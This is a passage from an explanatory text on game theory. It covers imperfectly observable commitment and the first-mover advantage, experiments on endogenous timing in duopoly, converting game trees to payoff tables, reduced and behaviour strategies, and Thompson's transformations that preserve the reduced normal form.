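So far, the follower has seen either exactly what the leader did or nothing at all. Often the follower sees the move imperfectly, as when a firm reads about a rival's new plant in the trade press and the story may be wrong. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first-mover advantage. The proof covers equilibria in pure strategies and assumes that every signal the follower might receive is possible whatever the leader has done.

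### A slightly unreliable signal

Bagwell illustrated the result with a small game, which Turocy (2016) solves by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader's payoff comes first, and the letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot.

| Leader | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players move at once, the leader picks C because it gives her 1 more than S whatever the follower picks. The follower therefore picks C too, and the leader gets 4. If he can see her action before he chooses, she picks S, he replies with S, and she gets 5.

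Now suppose he sees only a signal, s or c, which matches her action 99 times in 100. We have two pure strategies to check for the leader.

- She plays S for certain. In equilibrium he already expects this, so he takes a c signal for an error and plays S after either signal. She could then switch to C and get 6, so this is not an equilibrium.
- She plays C for certain. He takes an s signal for an error and always plays C. Switching to S would give her 3 instead of 4, so this is an equilibrium.

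The only pure equilibrium therefore has the same outcome as the simultaneous game. The argument doesn't depend on the 99% figure, so it also works with one error in a million. It fails only when there are no errors, because then a follower who expected S and saw C would know that the leader had deviated.

Subgame perfection doesn't restore the leader's advantage, because no subgame starts at the follower's nodes. Sequential equilibrium doesn't restore it either, since both signals occur with positive probability and the leader's strategy determines the follower's beliefs.

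A small cost of observing the leader's move can have the same effect as noise. If the follower is already sure what the leader has done, they have no reason to pay to check, and the leader can't gain from committing to a move that nobody checks. *The Fragility of Commitment* derives this result for many standard games, including competition in quantities and in prices. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes and make the more damaging ones less often.

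### Equilibria in which the leader randomises

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. The game has two mixed equilibria as well, and in one of them the leader nearly always plays S. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a wrong signal, it works like this:

1. The leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$.
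2. After an s signal, the follower is almost sure that she played S, so he plays S.
3. After a c signal, he has two explanations to weigh. Either she played S and the signal was wrong, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$, or she played C and the signal was right, with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. These are equal, and he gains 1 by matching her action in either case, so he is willing to randomise.
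4. He plays S after c with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$, which makes S and C equally good for her.

With 1% noise, she plays S 99% of the time and he answers a c signal with S about 49% of the time. Her average payoff is 4.99, almost the 5 she would get if he saw her action perfectly. Because she occasionally plays C, he can no longer dismiss a c signal as an error. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

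In the other mixed equilibrium she plays S with probability $\varepsilon$ and gets only slightly more than 4. A noisy signal therefore leaves three equilibria, and a modeller needs a reason to choose among them. Van Damme and Hurkens built on earlier work by John Harsanyi and Selten to develop a theory that selects the equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, except for special payoffs, a game with a little noise has at least one equilibrium outcome close to a subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game.

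Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the competing predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same equilibria as Bagwell's. Each noise level had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose S.

| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
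|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that no leader will choose S under noise. The mixed equilibrium near the leader's outcome predicts that about 20 leaders will choose S with 1% noise and 18 with 10%, and play moved towards those figures. (Without noise, the number choosing S fell after round 3, apparently because some students were bored.) Followers relied on the signal more than the mixed equilibrium requires. With 10% noise, they answered c with S in 7 of 48 cases, or 15%, while the formula above gives 37.5%. A leader facing such followers does better with S than with C, so she may choose S more because they trust the signal than because of any fine balance of probabilities.

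### Signals that rule some actions out

In Bagwell's model, the follower can dismiss any signal because both signals are possible after either action. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* applies its solution concept to a duopoly from a 1999 paper by Giovanni Maggi, where this is no longer true. Firms can choose any quantity in a range, and the follower's signal always falls within some distance of the leader's true output.

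Take the market used earlier, where the price is 12 minus total output, both firms produce 4 if they move at once, and a leader produces 6 to a follower's 3. Suppose the signal is never off by more than 0.1. If the leader produces 6, the follower sees a figure between 5.9 and 6.1 and knows that the true output lies between 5.8 and 6.2. Whatever he believes within that range, his best reply is between 2.9 and 3.1. The leader therefore earns at least

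$$6 \times (12 - 6 - 3.1) = 17.4,$$

compared with 16 from simultaneous moves and 18 with perfect observation. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* proves the general version: as the range of error shrinks, the leader's payoff in every sequential equilibrium approaches or exceeds the full leader's payoff.

Maggi found that in pure-strategy Nash equilibria the leader still produces the Cournot quantity, 4. If the follower expects her to produce 6, he produces 3 after every signal that an output of 6 could generate. She can then cut her output slightly towards 4 with almost no risk, because nearly all the signals it could generate are still in that range. She has no such incentive to deviate if he expects 4. But when the signal is precise, an equilibrium at 4 requires the follower to reply suboptimally to signals near 6, which an output of 4 could not generate.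 Sequential equilibrium rules out those replies, so the leader has to randomise.

| Result | Leader's actions | Possible signals | Equilibria covered | First-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagwell | Finitely many | The same after every action | All pure Nash | None |
| Van Damme and Hurkens | Finitely many | The same after every action | One mixed Nash | Almost full when noise is small |
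| Maggi | A continuous range | Depend on the action | All pure Nash | None |
| *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* | A continuous range | Depend on the action, within a narrow band | All sequential | Almost full when the band is narrow |

The follower's observation may also be accurate but coarse, as when she learns only whether the leader's output is at least 5. Bizzotto and colleagues show that the possible outcomes are then the same as when the leader can commit only to a range, so their earlier limits on what the leader can earn also apply here.

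### Doubt about whether the follower can see at all

Sometimes the leader doesn't know whether the follower will see its action clearly or not at all. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proposes a tree for this, with a defender as leader and an attacker as follower. Nature first decides, with a fixed probability, whether the attacker will observe the defender's strategy, and the defender doesn't learn the result.

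Suppose we add the same chance move to Bagwell's game. Let $p$ be the probability that the follower sees the leader's action. If he sees it, S gives her 5 and C gives her 4. If he doesn't, his reply can't depend on her action, so S gives her 1 less than C. She therefore plays S if $p$ is above 1/2 and C if it is below. A 99% chance of being seen gives her the full 5 in pure strategies, but a signal that is 99% accurate does not. The difference is that a follower who sees her action knows he has seen it correctly.

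In the quantity game the change is gradual. A leader who produces $q$ faces a reply of $(12-q)/2$ if the follower sees her output, and otherwise a fixed reply to the output he expects. Setting her marginal profit to zero, with his expectation correct, gives

$$q = \frac{12}{3-p}.$$

Her output rises from 4 when $p$ is 0 to 6 when $p$ is 1. At even odds she produces 4.8, he produces 3.6, and she earns 17.28, enough to give her more than half of the gain from full leadership.

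These trees assume that both players know $p$. In *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021) instead let players be unsure what others believe about observability, what others believe about those beliefs, and so on. In their example, two players who coordinate get (4, 2) from player 1's favourite outcome, (2, 4) from player 2's favourite, or (1, 1) from a poor outcome. If they fail to coordinate, both get 0. Everyone knows that player 1 moves first.

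Suppose player 2 can't see the move and both players know this, but player 2 thinks that player 1 takes it for granted that the move is visible. Player 2 then expects player 1 to choose her favourite, so he goes along with it. If she knows that he thinks this way, choosing her favourite is also her best reply. The same reasoning works if the mistaken belief is at a higher level, so two players may agree through many layers of belief that the move is hidden and still have only one reasonable way to play.

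Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that in a class of games that includes many coordination games, almost all such patterns of belief lead to the equilibrium of the simultaneous game that is best for the first mover. This could explain why people who know the order but can't see the move often settle on the equilibrium the first mover prefers. The result gives less support to a quantity leader's advantage. If firm 2 expects an output of 6, it produces 3, but a firm 1 that expects this and knows firm 2 can't see its output produces 4.5. Firm 2's reply to that is 3.75, and further rounds of this reasoning bring both firms towards 4.

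If either player might be the one who sees the other's move, neither is certain to have the first-mover advantage. The theory then no longer predicts which player's favourite outcome they will choose, but it does rule out the poor outcome as a robust prediction.

### Letting the players choose when to move

A modeller may also have no reason to put either player first. In 1990 Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two models in which firms choose when to move. The models differ in what a firm has to do to move early.

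With observable delay, each firm first announces whether it will produce in period 1 or period 2. Both learn the announcements and then choose quantities in the periods they announced. With action commitment, a firm can move early only by fixing its quantity, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees any quantity its rival has fixed.

The experiments on these models use a market with a price of 30 minus total output and a cost of 6 per unit. Compared with the earlier example, quantities double and profits quadruple. Simultaneous firms produce 8 and earn 64 each, while a leader produces 12 and earns 72, and its follower produces 6 and earns 36. Solving the quantity stage first turns observable delay into a small table:

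| Firm 1 | Firm 2: period 1 | Firm 2: period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 64, 64 | 72, 36 |
| Period 2 | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

Period 1 is better whatever the other firm announces. A firm that chooses it earns 64 instead of 36 if its rival also chooses period 1, and 72 instead of 64 if its rival chooses period 2. Both firms therefore move early and produce 8 each. In the earlier example of price competition, each firm would want to move at a different time from its rival, because simultaneous firms earned 16 each, a leader 18 and a follower 25.

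*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) reduces the choice in that game to three options: commit to 12, commit to 8, or wait.

| Firm 1 | Firm 2: commits to 12 | Firm 2: commits to 8 | Firm 2: waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to 12 | 0, 0 | 48, 32 | 72, 36 |
| Commits to 8 | 32, 48 | 64, 64 | 64, 64 |
| Waits | 36, 72 | 64, 64 | 64, 64 |

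In two of the three pure equilibria, one firm commits to 12 while the other waits. In the third, both commit to 8. Waiting is never worse than committing to 8, and it is better if the rival commits to 12, so Hamilton and Slutsky set aside the third equilibrium. The remaining two each have a leader and a follower, so action commitment predicts moves in turn, whereas observable delay predicts simultaneous moves.

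### Experiments on timing

Huck, Müller and Normann (2002), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested action commitment. Students played 30 rounds with randomly changing partners, choosing a period and, in the main version, a whole quantity from 3 to 15. They committed early in 61% of choices. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto report how the markets turned out:

| Outcome | Share of markets |
|---|---|
| Both produce 8 or 9, at any time | 23.8% |
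| Leader produces 12, follower 6 | 0.9% |
| Leader produces 10 or 11, follower 7 | 6.5% |
| Leader produces 10 to 12, follower more than the best reply | 11.9% |
| One commits to 10 to 12 and the other to 8 or 9 | 12.6% |
| Both commit to 10 to 12 | 6.3% |
| Both produce 6 or 7 | 6.1% |
| Other | 32% |

Only 7.4% of markets had a leader and a follower who responded even roughly as predicted. The share was 13.4% in the first five rounds, so the predicted outcome became rarer with experience. The game also has a symmetric equilibrium in which each firm commits to 10 with probability 2/5 and otherwise waits. In that equilibrium, 48% of markets would have a leader with 10 and a follower with 7, far more than actually did.

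*Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006) reports an experiment on the same market with observable delay, where theory predicts that both firms will move in period 1, with no leader or follower. Fifty students at Royal Holloway in London changed partners at random each round, and another 20 stayed in fixed pairs. With changing partners, the share who chose period 1 rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten, still well below the predicted 100%. In those last ten rounds, both firms moved early in 55% of these markets, one firm moved in each period in 35%, and both moved late in 10%.

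The profits help to explain why many students kept waiting:

| Timing | Predicted profits | Average profits, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both in period 1 | 64 each | 56.2 each |
| One in each period | Leader 72, follower 36 | Leader 48.7, follower 46.3 |
| Both in period 2 | 64 each | 55.9 each |

At the observed profits, a firm whose rival moves late does better by moving late too. Moving early is therefore no longer dominant, and the timing game has two equilibria, one where both firms move early and one where both move late. Leaders earned little because followers didn't cut their output in response. Leaders produced 9.3 on average and followers 9.0. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a follower can punish a leader at little loss to itself. If the leader produces 10, a follower that produces 8 instead of its best reply of 7 lowers its own profit by 1 and the leader's by 10.

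The two experiments gave similar results even though the theory predicts opposite outcomes. Both firms produced exactly 8 in 16.0% of markets under observable delay with changing partners and in 14.4% under action commitment. Throughout, only about half of the choices in the fixed pairs were for period 1. Some of these pairs seem to have waited to signal that they didn't mean to exploit each other. By the last ten rounds, firms earned 61.9 each when both waited and 41.0 when both moved early.

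Difficulty in coordinating may be one reason for the lack of leaders under action commitment. Nothing in the game determines which of two identical firms should lead, and if both commit to 12, both earn nothing. Different costs might settle this. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, argue that committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs, so the one with lower costs should lead. But in an experiment with unequal costs, published in 2005, Fonseca, Huck and Normann still found simultaneous play more often than anything else. Under observable delay the predicted equilibrium is unique, but coordination may still matter. At the profits students actually earned, it was an equilibrium for both firms to move early and also for both to move late. Fonseca and colleagues give this as one reason why the shift to period 1 remained incomplete.

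Dislike of unequal profits fits more of the evidence, including followers who produce too much and leaders who learn to hold back. Santos-Pinto (2008), in *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets*, found that it can explain most of the results but not the tendency to wait. Some of the London students said they waited to react to the other firm, and people in other experiments have put off decisions even when they gained nothing by waiting.

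Carvalho and Santos-Pinto explain waiting by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. A player who expects the rival to choose at random waits to respond to the rival's choice. If two such players meet, both wait and then produce 8. A player who expects to meet one of these waiting players commits early, but to less than 12, in case the rival chooses at random after all. With some error added, this model fitted the action-commitment data better than a noisy version of equilibrium play, though it did less well at predicting which quantities between 8 and 12 people would choose.

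### What to vary when the order is in doubt

If the simultaneous game and both sequential versions give different payoffs, a modeller can change the doubtful parts of the order one at a time to see how much the prediction depends on each.

- **The chance of being seen.** Add a chance move that decides whether the follower sees the action, and look for the probability at which the leader's choice changes. If any plausible value lies well to one side of it, the doubt doesn't matter.
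- **The kind of error.** Replace clear observation with a noisy signal and compute the mixed equilibria as well as the pure ones. Check whether a signal can ever prove that the leader did not take some action, and whether the follower has to pay to look.
- **Beliefs about observation.** If the players could disagree about who can see what, treat a prediction that needs everyone to agree on it as fragile.
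- **The rules for moving early.** Try both announcing a time and committing to an action. In a market, the modeller should ask whether a firm can reserve the first move before it decides how much to produce.
- **The follower's reply.** Let the follower depart slightly from the best reply. In the experimental market, a leader who produces 12 earns 72 if the follower makes 6 but only 60 if the follower makes 7. The follower gives up 1 by doing so, and the leader ends up with less than the 64 from simultaneous moves.

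## Turning a game tree into a payoff table

A tree is usually the easier way to describe a situation where people move in turn, but many methods for finding equilibria start from a payoff table. A modeller can convert any finite tree to a table in five steps.

1. For each player, list the information sets and the actions available at each.
2. Form every complete plan by picking one action at each of the player's information sets, in all possible combinations. Each combination is one strategy.
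3. For each combination of the players' plans, start at the root and follow the planned actions to an end. At a chance move, follow every branch and average the payoffs, weighting them by probability.
4. Write the resulting payoffs in the cell for that combination.
5. If two of a player's strategies give everyone the same payoffs whatever the other players do, merge them.

Myerson's card game involves averaging over chance. Player 1 has two information sets, one for each colour, and four plans. Player 2 has one information set and two plans, to meet a raise or to pass. The game is zero-sum, so the table needs only player 1's payoffs:

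| Player 1's plan | Player 2 meets | Player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise on both | 0 | 1 |
| Raise on red, fold on black | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fold on red, raise on black | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fold on both | 0 | 0 |

For example, if player 1 raises only on red and player 2 meets, player 1 wins 2 on red and loses 1 on black, which averages 0.5. No two rows or columns are the same, so none can be merged. In the equilibrium found earlier, player 1 mixes the top two rows, which gives him an average of 1/3 in either column.

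### When the second player sees the first move

Here is a small game from Sakos, with two of the actions relabelled. Player 2 sees player 1's move before replying.

```
Player 1
├── X ──> Player 2
│         ├── A ──> (3, 2)
│         └── B ──> (0, 0)
└── Y ──> Player 2
          ├── A ──> (1, 1)
          └── B ──> (2, 3)
```

Player 1 has two strategies. Player 2 has two information sets with two actions at each, so she has four:

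| Player 1 | A always | B always | A after X, B after Y | B after X, A after Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A common mistake is to reason that player 2 moves once and has two actions, so she must have two strategies. That leads to a smaller table:

| Player 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

This is the correct table for a different game, in which player 2 can't see player 1's move. It leaves out the two plans in which her reply depends on what he did. One of those, A after X and B after Y, gives her the highest payoff available in each row, and backward induction selects it. Player 1 then chooses X and gets 3.

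The smaller table has two pure equilibria, X with A and Y with B, and nothing in it favours either one. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose at random and average 1.5 each. This random play can't happen if player 2 sees player 1's move, because she would make her best reply to each action, and player 1 would prefer X. The full table has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Y and player 2 always plays B, but it depends on an empty threat to play B after X, which would give her 0 instead of 2.

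To avoid the mistake, count the plans before drawing the table. If the first player has $k$ actions, and the second player sees which one was played and has $m$ replies to each, the second player has

$$\underbrace{m \times m \times \cdots \times m}_{k \text{ times}} = m^k$$

plans. If the number of replies varies, multiply the separate numbers together. With 10 actions and 10 replies to each, the tree has 100 ends, but the second player has 10 billion plans and the table has 100 billion cells.

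### Merging duplicate strategies

Duplicates often appear when a player can move more than once. In an example from the textbook chapters *Sequential Games* (2026), a referee puts a dollar on a table. Player 1 can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If he leaves it, the referee adds another dollar and player 2 can take both or leave them. The players continue taking turns this way until there are four dollars. If player 2 leaves the four dollars, player 1 gets them.

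Each player has two decisions and therefore four strategies. In the table, "take, leave" means taking the money at the player's first decision and leaving it at the second.

| Player 1 | Take, take | Take, leave | Leave, take | Leave, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take, take | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Take, leave | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Leave, take | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Leave, leave | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

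The top two rows are identical because a player who takes the first dollar never gets to a second decision. The first two columns are identical for the same reason. Merging them leaves a reduced table with three rows and three columns:

| Player 1 | Take | Leave, take | Leave, leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Leave, take | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Leave, leave | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

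"Take" is a reduced strategy, a plan that leaves out the choices its own earlier moves make unreachable. Reduced strategies usually match the rows and columns of the reduced table, but there can be more reduced strategies than rows and columns if two ends of the tree have the same payoffs. Suppose the entrant in the entry game could stay out either by doing nothing or by giving its plans away, with payoffs of (0, 4) in both cases. These are different reduced strategies because they lead to different ends, but they share a row in the reduced table.

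A player who has $n$ decisions in a row, each to stop or continue, has $2^n$ full strategies. There are only $n + 1$ reduced ones, because the player can stop at any of the $n$ decisions or never stop. In the six-stage centipede game each player has three decisions, and so eight full strategies and four reduced ones:

| Player 1's reduced strategy | Decisions it rules out | Full strategies it combines |
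|---|---|---|
| Stop at stage 1 | Stages 3 and 5 | 4 |
| Stop at stage 3 | Stage 5 | 2 |
| Stop at stage 5 | None | 1 |
| Never stop | None | 1 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the numbers of actions at the decisions that the plan rules out. The full table has 64 cells and the reduced one has 16, while the tree has seven ends.

Merging doesn't always shrink the table. Battigalli (2026) shows in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* that full and reduced strategies are the same whenever no player moves more than once on any path through the tree. The second player who sees one of 10 actions moves only once, so all 10 billion plans remain. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that even the reduced table can grow exponentially, which is why computer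 methods often avoid building it.

Merging can also change a prediction if the theory assumes that some players choose at random. In one of Battigalli's examples, player 1 can end the game with 2 for each player or hand over to player 2, who faces two choices in a row. If player 2 gets both right, each player gets 7. A mistake at either choice ends the game with nothing for anyone. Player 2 has four full strategies, one of which gets both choices right. If player 1 thinks all four are equally likely, handing over gives him an average of $7/4 = 1.75$, so he ends the game. But player 2 has only three reduced strategies, because a mistake at the first choice makes the second irrelevant. If player 1 thinks these are equally likely, handing over gives him an average of $7/3$, or about 2.33, so he hands over.

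### Why plans cover decisions they rule out

A full strategy includes what a player would do after breaking his own plan, which seems odd. Reduced strategies leave those moves out and are enough for finding Nash equilibria. The full table of the four-dollar game has four pure equilibria and the reduced table has one, but player 1 takes the first dollar in all of them.

A modeller needs the full plans to check whether the other players' choices make sense. In the centipede game, backward induction has player 1 stop at stage 1, partly because player 2 would stop at stage 2. She would stop there because she expects him to stop at stage 3. The reduced strategy "stop at stage 1" leaves out what he would do at stage 3, so the modeller can't use it to test whether her choice is a best reply.

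Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. Player 1 doesn't intend to reach stage 3, so his choice there is better understood as what player 2 expects him to do.

Players can also form a full plan while working out their own decisions. In another example from *Sequential Games*, Ann can take a payoff of 2 or play the battle of the sexes with Bob. In that game she gets 3 if both choose her favourite, 1 if both choose his, and 0 if they fail to match. If she thinks Bob will choose her favourite with probability $q$, playing is worth $3q$ if she chooses her favourite and $1-q$ if she chooses his. Playing is therefore worth more than 2 only when $q$ is above 2/3. If $q$ is 1/2, she takes the 2, but in reaching that decision she has also worked out that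 she would choose her favourite if she played. *Sequential Games* acknowledges that she could instead compare her three courses of action directly and plan only to take the 2.

### Mixed and behaviour strategies

A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at random, while a player using a behaviour strategy draws a move at random at each information set. Kuhn's theorem states that, for a player with perfect recall, every strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind, which gives each end of the tree the same probability whatever the other players do.

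Suppose player 1 in the four-dollar game draws his plan with these probabilities:

| Plan | Original probability | Probability after converting to a behaviour strategy and back |
|---|---|---|
| Take, take | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Take, leave | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Leave, take | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Leave, leave | 1/3 | 1/3 |

He leaves the first dollar with probability $1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2$. If play reaches his second decision, he must have drawn one of the plans that leave the first dollar, so he takes the money there with probability

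$$\frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

These two probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, make up the behaviour strategy. To convert it back, he multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices. For example, "take, take" gets $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. The last column splits the probability of taking the first dollar between two plans differently from the original, but this doesn't affect play because both plans end the game immediately.

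The proof uses the same division. Take any end of the tree, and let $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_k$ be the player's own actions on the way there. Let $r(a_j)$ be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to plans containing all of the actions from $a_1$ to $a_j$. The behaviour strategy plays $a_1$ with probability $r(a_1)$ and each later action $a_j$ with probability $r(a_j)/r(a_{j-1})$. The probability that the player makes all of these choices is then

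$$r(a_1) \times \frac{r(a_2)}{r(a_1)} \times \cdots \times \frac{r(a_k)}{r(a_{k-1})} = r(a_k),$$

the same as under the mixed strategy. If one of the denominators is zero, the player never gets that far and any probabilities will do.

Perfect recall matters because a behaviour strategy assigns only one probability to each action at an information set. With perfect recall, the player has taken the same actions on the way to every node in the set, so the ratio is the same at all of them. A player who has forgotten an earlier action might need different ratios at different nodes.

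In the other direction, each plan gets the product of the probabilities of its choices, as in the example. The probability of reaching a particular end is the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that contain the player's actions on the path to it. The probabilities of the choices at the player's other information sets add up to 1, so this sum equals the product of the probabilities of the player's actions along the path.

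A behaviour strategy is also much shorter to write down. For a player with 10 decisions to stop or continue, a mixed strategy over the full plans takes 1,023 probabilities and a behaviour strategy takes 10.

### Players who forget

The course slides *Games in Extensive Form* give an example in which a mixed strategy has no equivalent behaviour strategy. A player chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. With a mixed strategy, he can toss a coin before play to decide between "left both times" and "right both times", so his choices always match and each side comes up half the time. With a behaviour strategy, he draws separately at each choice. If both sides have some chance at each draw, his choices will sometimes differ.

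This can affect payoffs. Suppose an opponent guesses left or right without seeing anything, and the player gets 1 if his two choices match each other and differ from the guess, and 0 otherwise. With the mixed strategy he averages 1/2 whatever the opponent guesses. With a behaviour strategy that chooses left with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second, he averages $(1-p)(1-q)$ if the opponent guesses left and $pq$ if the opponent guesses right. The most he can guarantee with a behaviour strategy is 1/4, by setting both probabilities to 1/2.

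The coin toss before play helps the forgetful player because it replaces some of what he would otherwise have to remember. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows more generally that, without perfect recall, strategies can contain information that the information sets leave out. A modeller therefore has to decide whether the player could keep to a plan chosen in advance. Two teammates who agree on a plan and then play without communicating could do so, even if the model treats them as one forgetful player.

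The forgetful driver has the opposite problem. He wants to take the second exit, but he can't tell the two exits apart. He can plan only to turn off at both or to drive past both, so no mixed strategy lets him take the second exit. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the second exit one time in four. A payoff table built from his plans would leave out this result. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) proposes pruning such branches from the tree because no pure strategy reaches them, but a modeller who allows behaviour strategies should keep them.

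The theorem also depends on how players evaluate risk. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives a game with perfect recall in which the equivalence fails. The players in this game consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each strategy by its worst case. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) extends the theorem to players who are unaware of some possible moves. With perfect recall, each mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, as long as players don't form false beliefs about past events they are unaware of.

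### From a table back to a tree

To turn a payoff table into a tree, put one player at the root and draw a branch for each of that player's strategies. At the end of every branch, put a node for the next player, and join all of these nodes in one information set. Repeat this for any remaining players, then copy the payoffs from the cells to the ends. Applied to the smaller table for X and Y, this gives:

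```
Player 1
├── X ──> Player 2 (set d)
│         ├── A ──> (3, 2)
│         └── B ──> (0, 0)
└── Y ──> Player 2 (set d)
          ├── A ──> (1, 1)
          └── B ──> (2, 3)
```

The tree isn't unique, because player 2 could go at the root instead, with player 1's nodes joined. A three-player table has six such trees, one for each order of the players. In *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000) argue that the choice matters more than theorists usually assume. Rapoport's experiments suggest that putting player 1 at the root in the battle of the sexes may make her favourite outcome seem the natural one. It also hides that the two players are in the same position.

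One way to treat the players alike is to add a chance move that picks the order of play, which the players don't learn. Sudhölter and colleagues prove that only one general method of drawing trees preserves every symmetry of the table, stays consistent when strategies are removed, and keeps the tree as small as possible. A simpler solution is to let both players move at a single node, with one branch for each pair of actions. *Sequential Games* describes this as legitimate but uncommon.

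Converting a tree to a table and back may not return the original tree. The 2 by 4 table above came from a tree with four ends, in which player 2 sees the first move and has two replies. Converting the table back gives a tree with eight ends, in which she picks one of four complete plans without seeing player 1's move. Both trees have the same payoff table, and theorists disagree about whether that makes them the same game.

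## Judging whether the payoff table leaves out anything that matters

Many game theorists have held that a payoff table contains everything needed to solve any tree that produces it. Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, describes this "sufficiency" principle as the traditional view and rejects it. If the principle is right, two trees with the same table are equivalent in every way that matters, and a modeller can convert a tree to a table and use only the table.

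The traditional defence of the payoff table, which Myerson attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that rational players lose nothing by choosing complete plans before play begins. The table describes this simultaneous choice.

The defence works well for decisions that play might reach. If a plan included a poor choice at one of them, the player could raise the plan's average payoff by changing that choice, so the plan would not have been the best at the start. The defence is weaker for decisions that play will not reach, because a poor choice there, such as the incumbent's plan to fight, does not lower the player's payoff.

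In the table's defense, it also shows that planning to fight never gives the incumbent more than planning to accommodate, and gives it less if the entrant comes in. Theorists call such a strategy weakly dominated, and a rule against using one would remove the empty threat without a tree. So the dispute is about whether rules that use only the table can always replace the tree.

### Four changes that keep the table the same

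In a 1952 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, F. B. Thompson described four small changes to a tree that never alter its reduced table.

1. Swap two moves when the second mover can't see the first, as with Alice's and Bob's sealed bids.
2. Merge two consecutive moves by one player who learns nothing in between. A choice between Out and In, followed by a choice between T and B, becomes a single choice among Out, T and B. The reverse change splits one move into two.
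3. Add or remove a superfluous move, one that makes no difference to the result.
4. Change what a player remembers about his own earlier moves. Theorists call this inflation or deflation.

The third change can turn the entry game into a simultaneous one. After Out, the modeller gives the incumbent a choice that has no effect, and joins this new node to the one after In:

```
Entrant
├── Out ──> Incumbent (set e)
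│           ├── Accommodate ──> (0, 4)
│           └── Fight ────────> (0, 4)
└── In ───> Incumbent (set e)
            ├── Accommodate ──> (2, 2)
            └── Fight ────────> (−1, 1)
```

The incumbent still has two plans, and the payoff table is unchanged. But the incumbent now chooses without knowing whether the entrant has come in, so no subgame starts at its nodes. The strategy pair Out and Fight, which subgame perfection ruled out in the original tree, is subgame perfect in this one.

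For the fourth change, take a player who chooses left or right twice. If he remembers his first choice, he has three information sets and eight full plans, which merge into four reduced ones. If he forgets it, he has two information sets and four plans, which give the same reduced table.

Thompson proved that two finite trees without chance moves have the same reduced table exactly when a series of these changes turns one into the other, apart from differences in labels. According to *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens later added a change that replaces a final chance move with the average of the payoffs that follow it.

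The game from the previous section in which player 2 sees X or Y and then replies with A or B shows how such a chain works.

1. After X, add a superfluous move in which player 2 states what she would have done after Y. After Y, add one in which she states what she would have done after X. Arrange the nodes so that she always answers for X first and Y second, without knowing which answer counts.
2. As drawn, she forgets her first answer before giving the second. Give her back this memory.
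3. Merge her two answers into a single choice among four complete plans.

The result is the simultaneous tree with eight ends that the modeller would get by drawing a tree directly from the payoff table. Any other tree with the same reduced table leads to this same simultaneous tree, once the modeller removes duplicate strategies and puts the players in the same order. The modeller can therefore turn the original tree into the other one by following the first chain of steps forward and the second backward.

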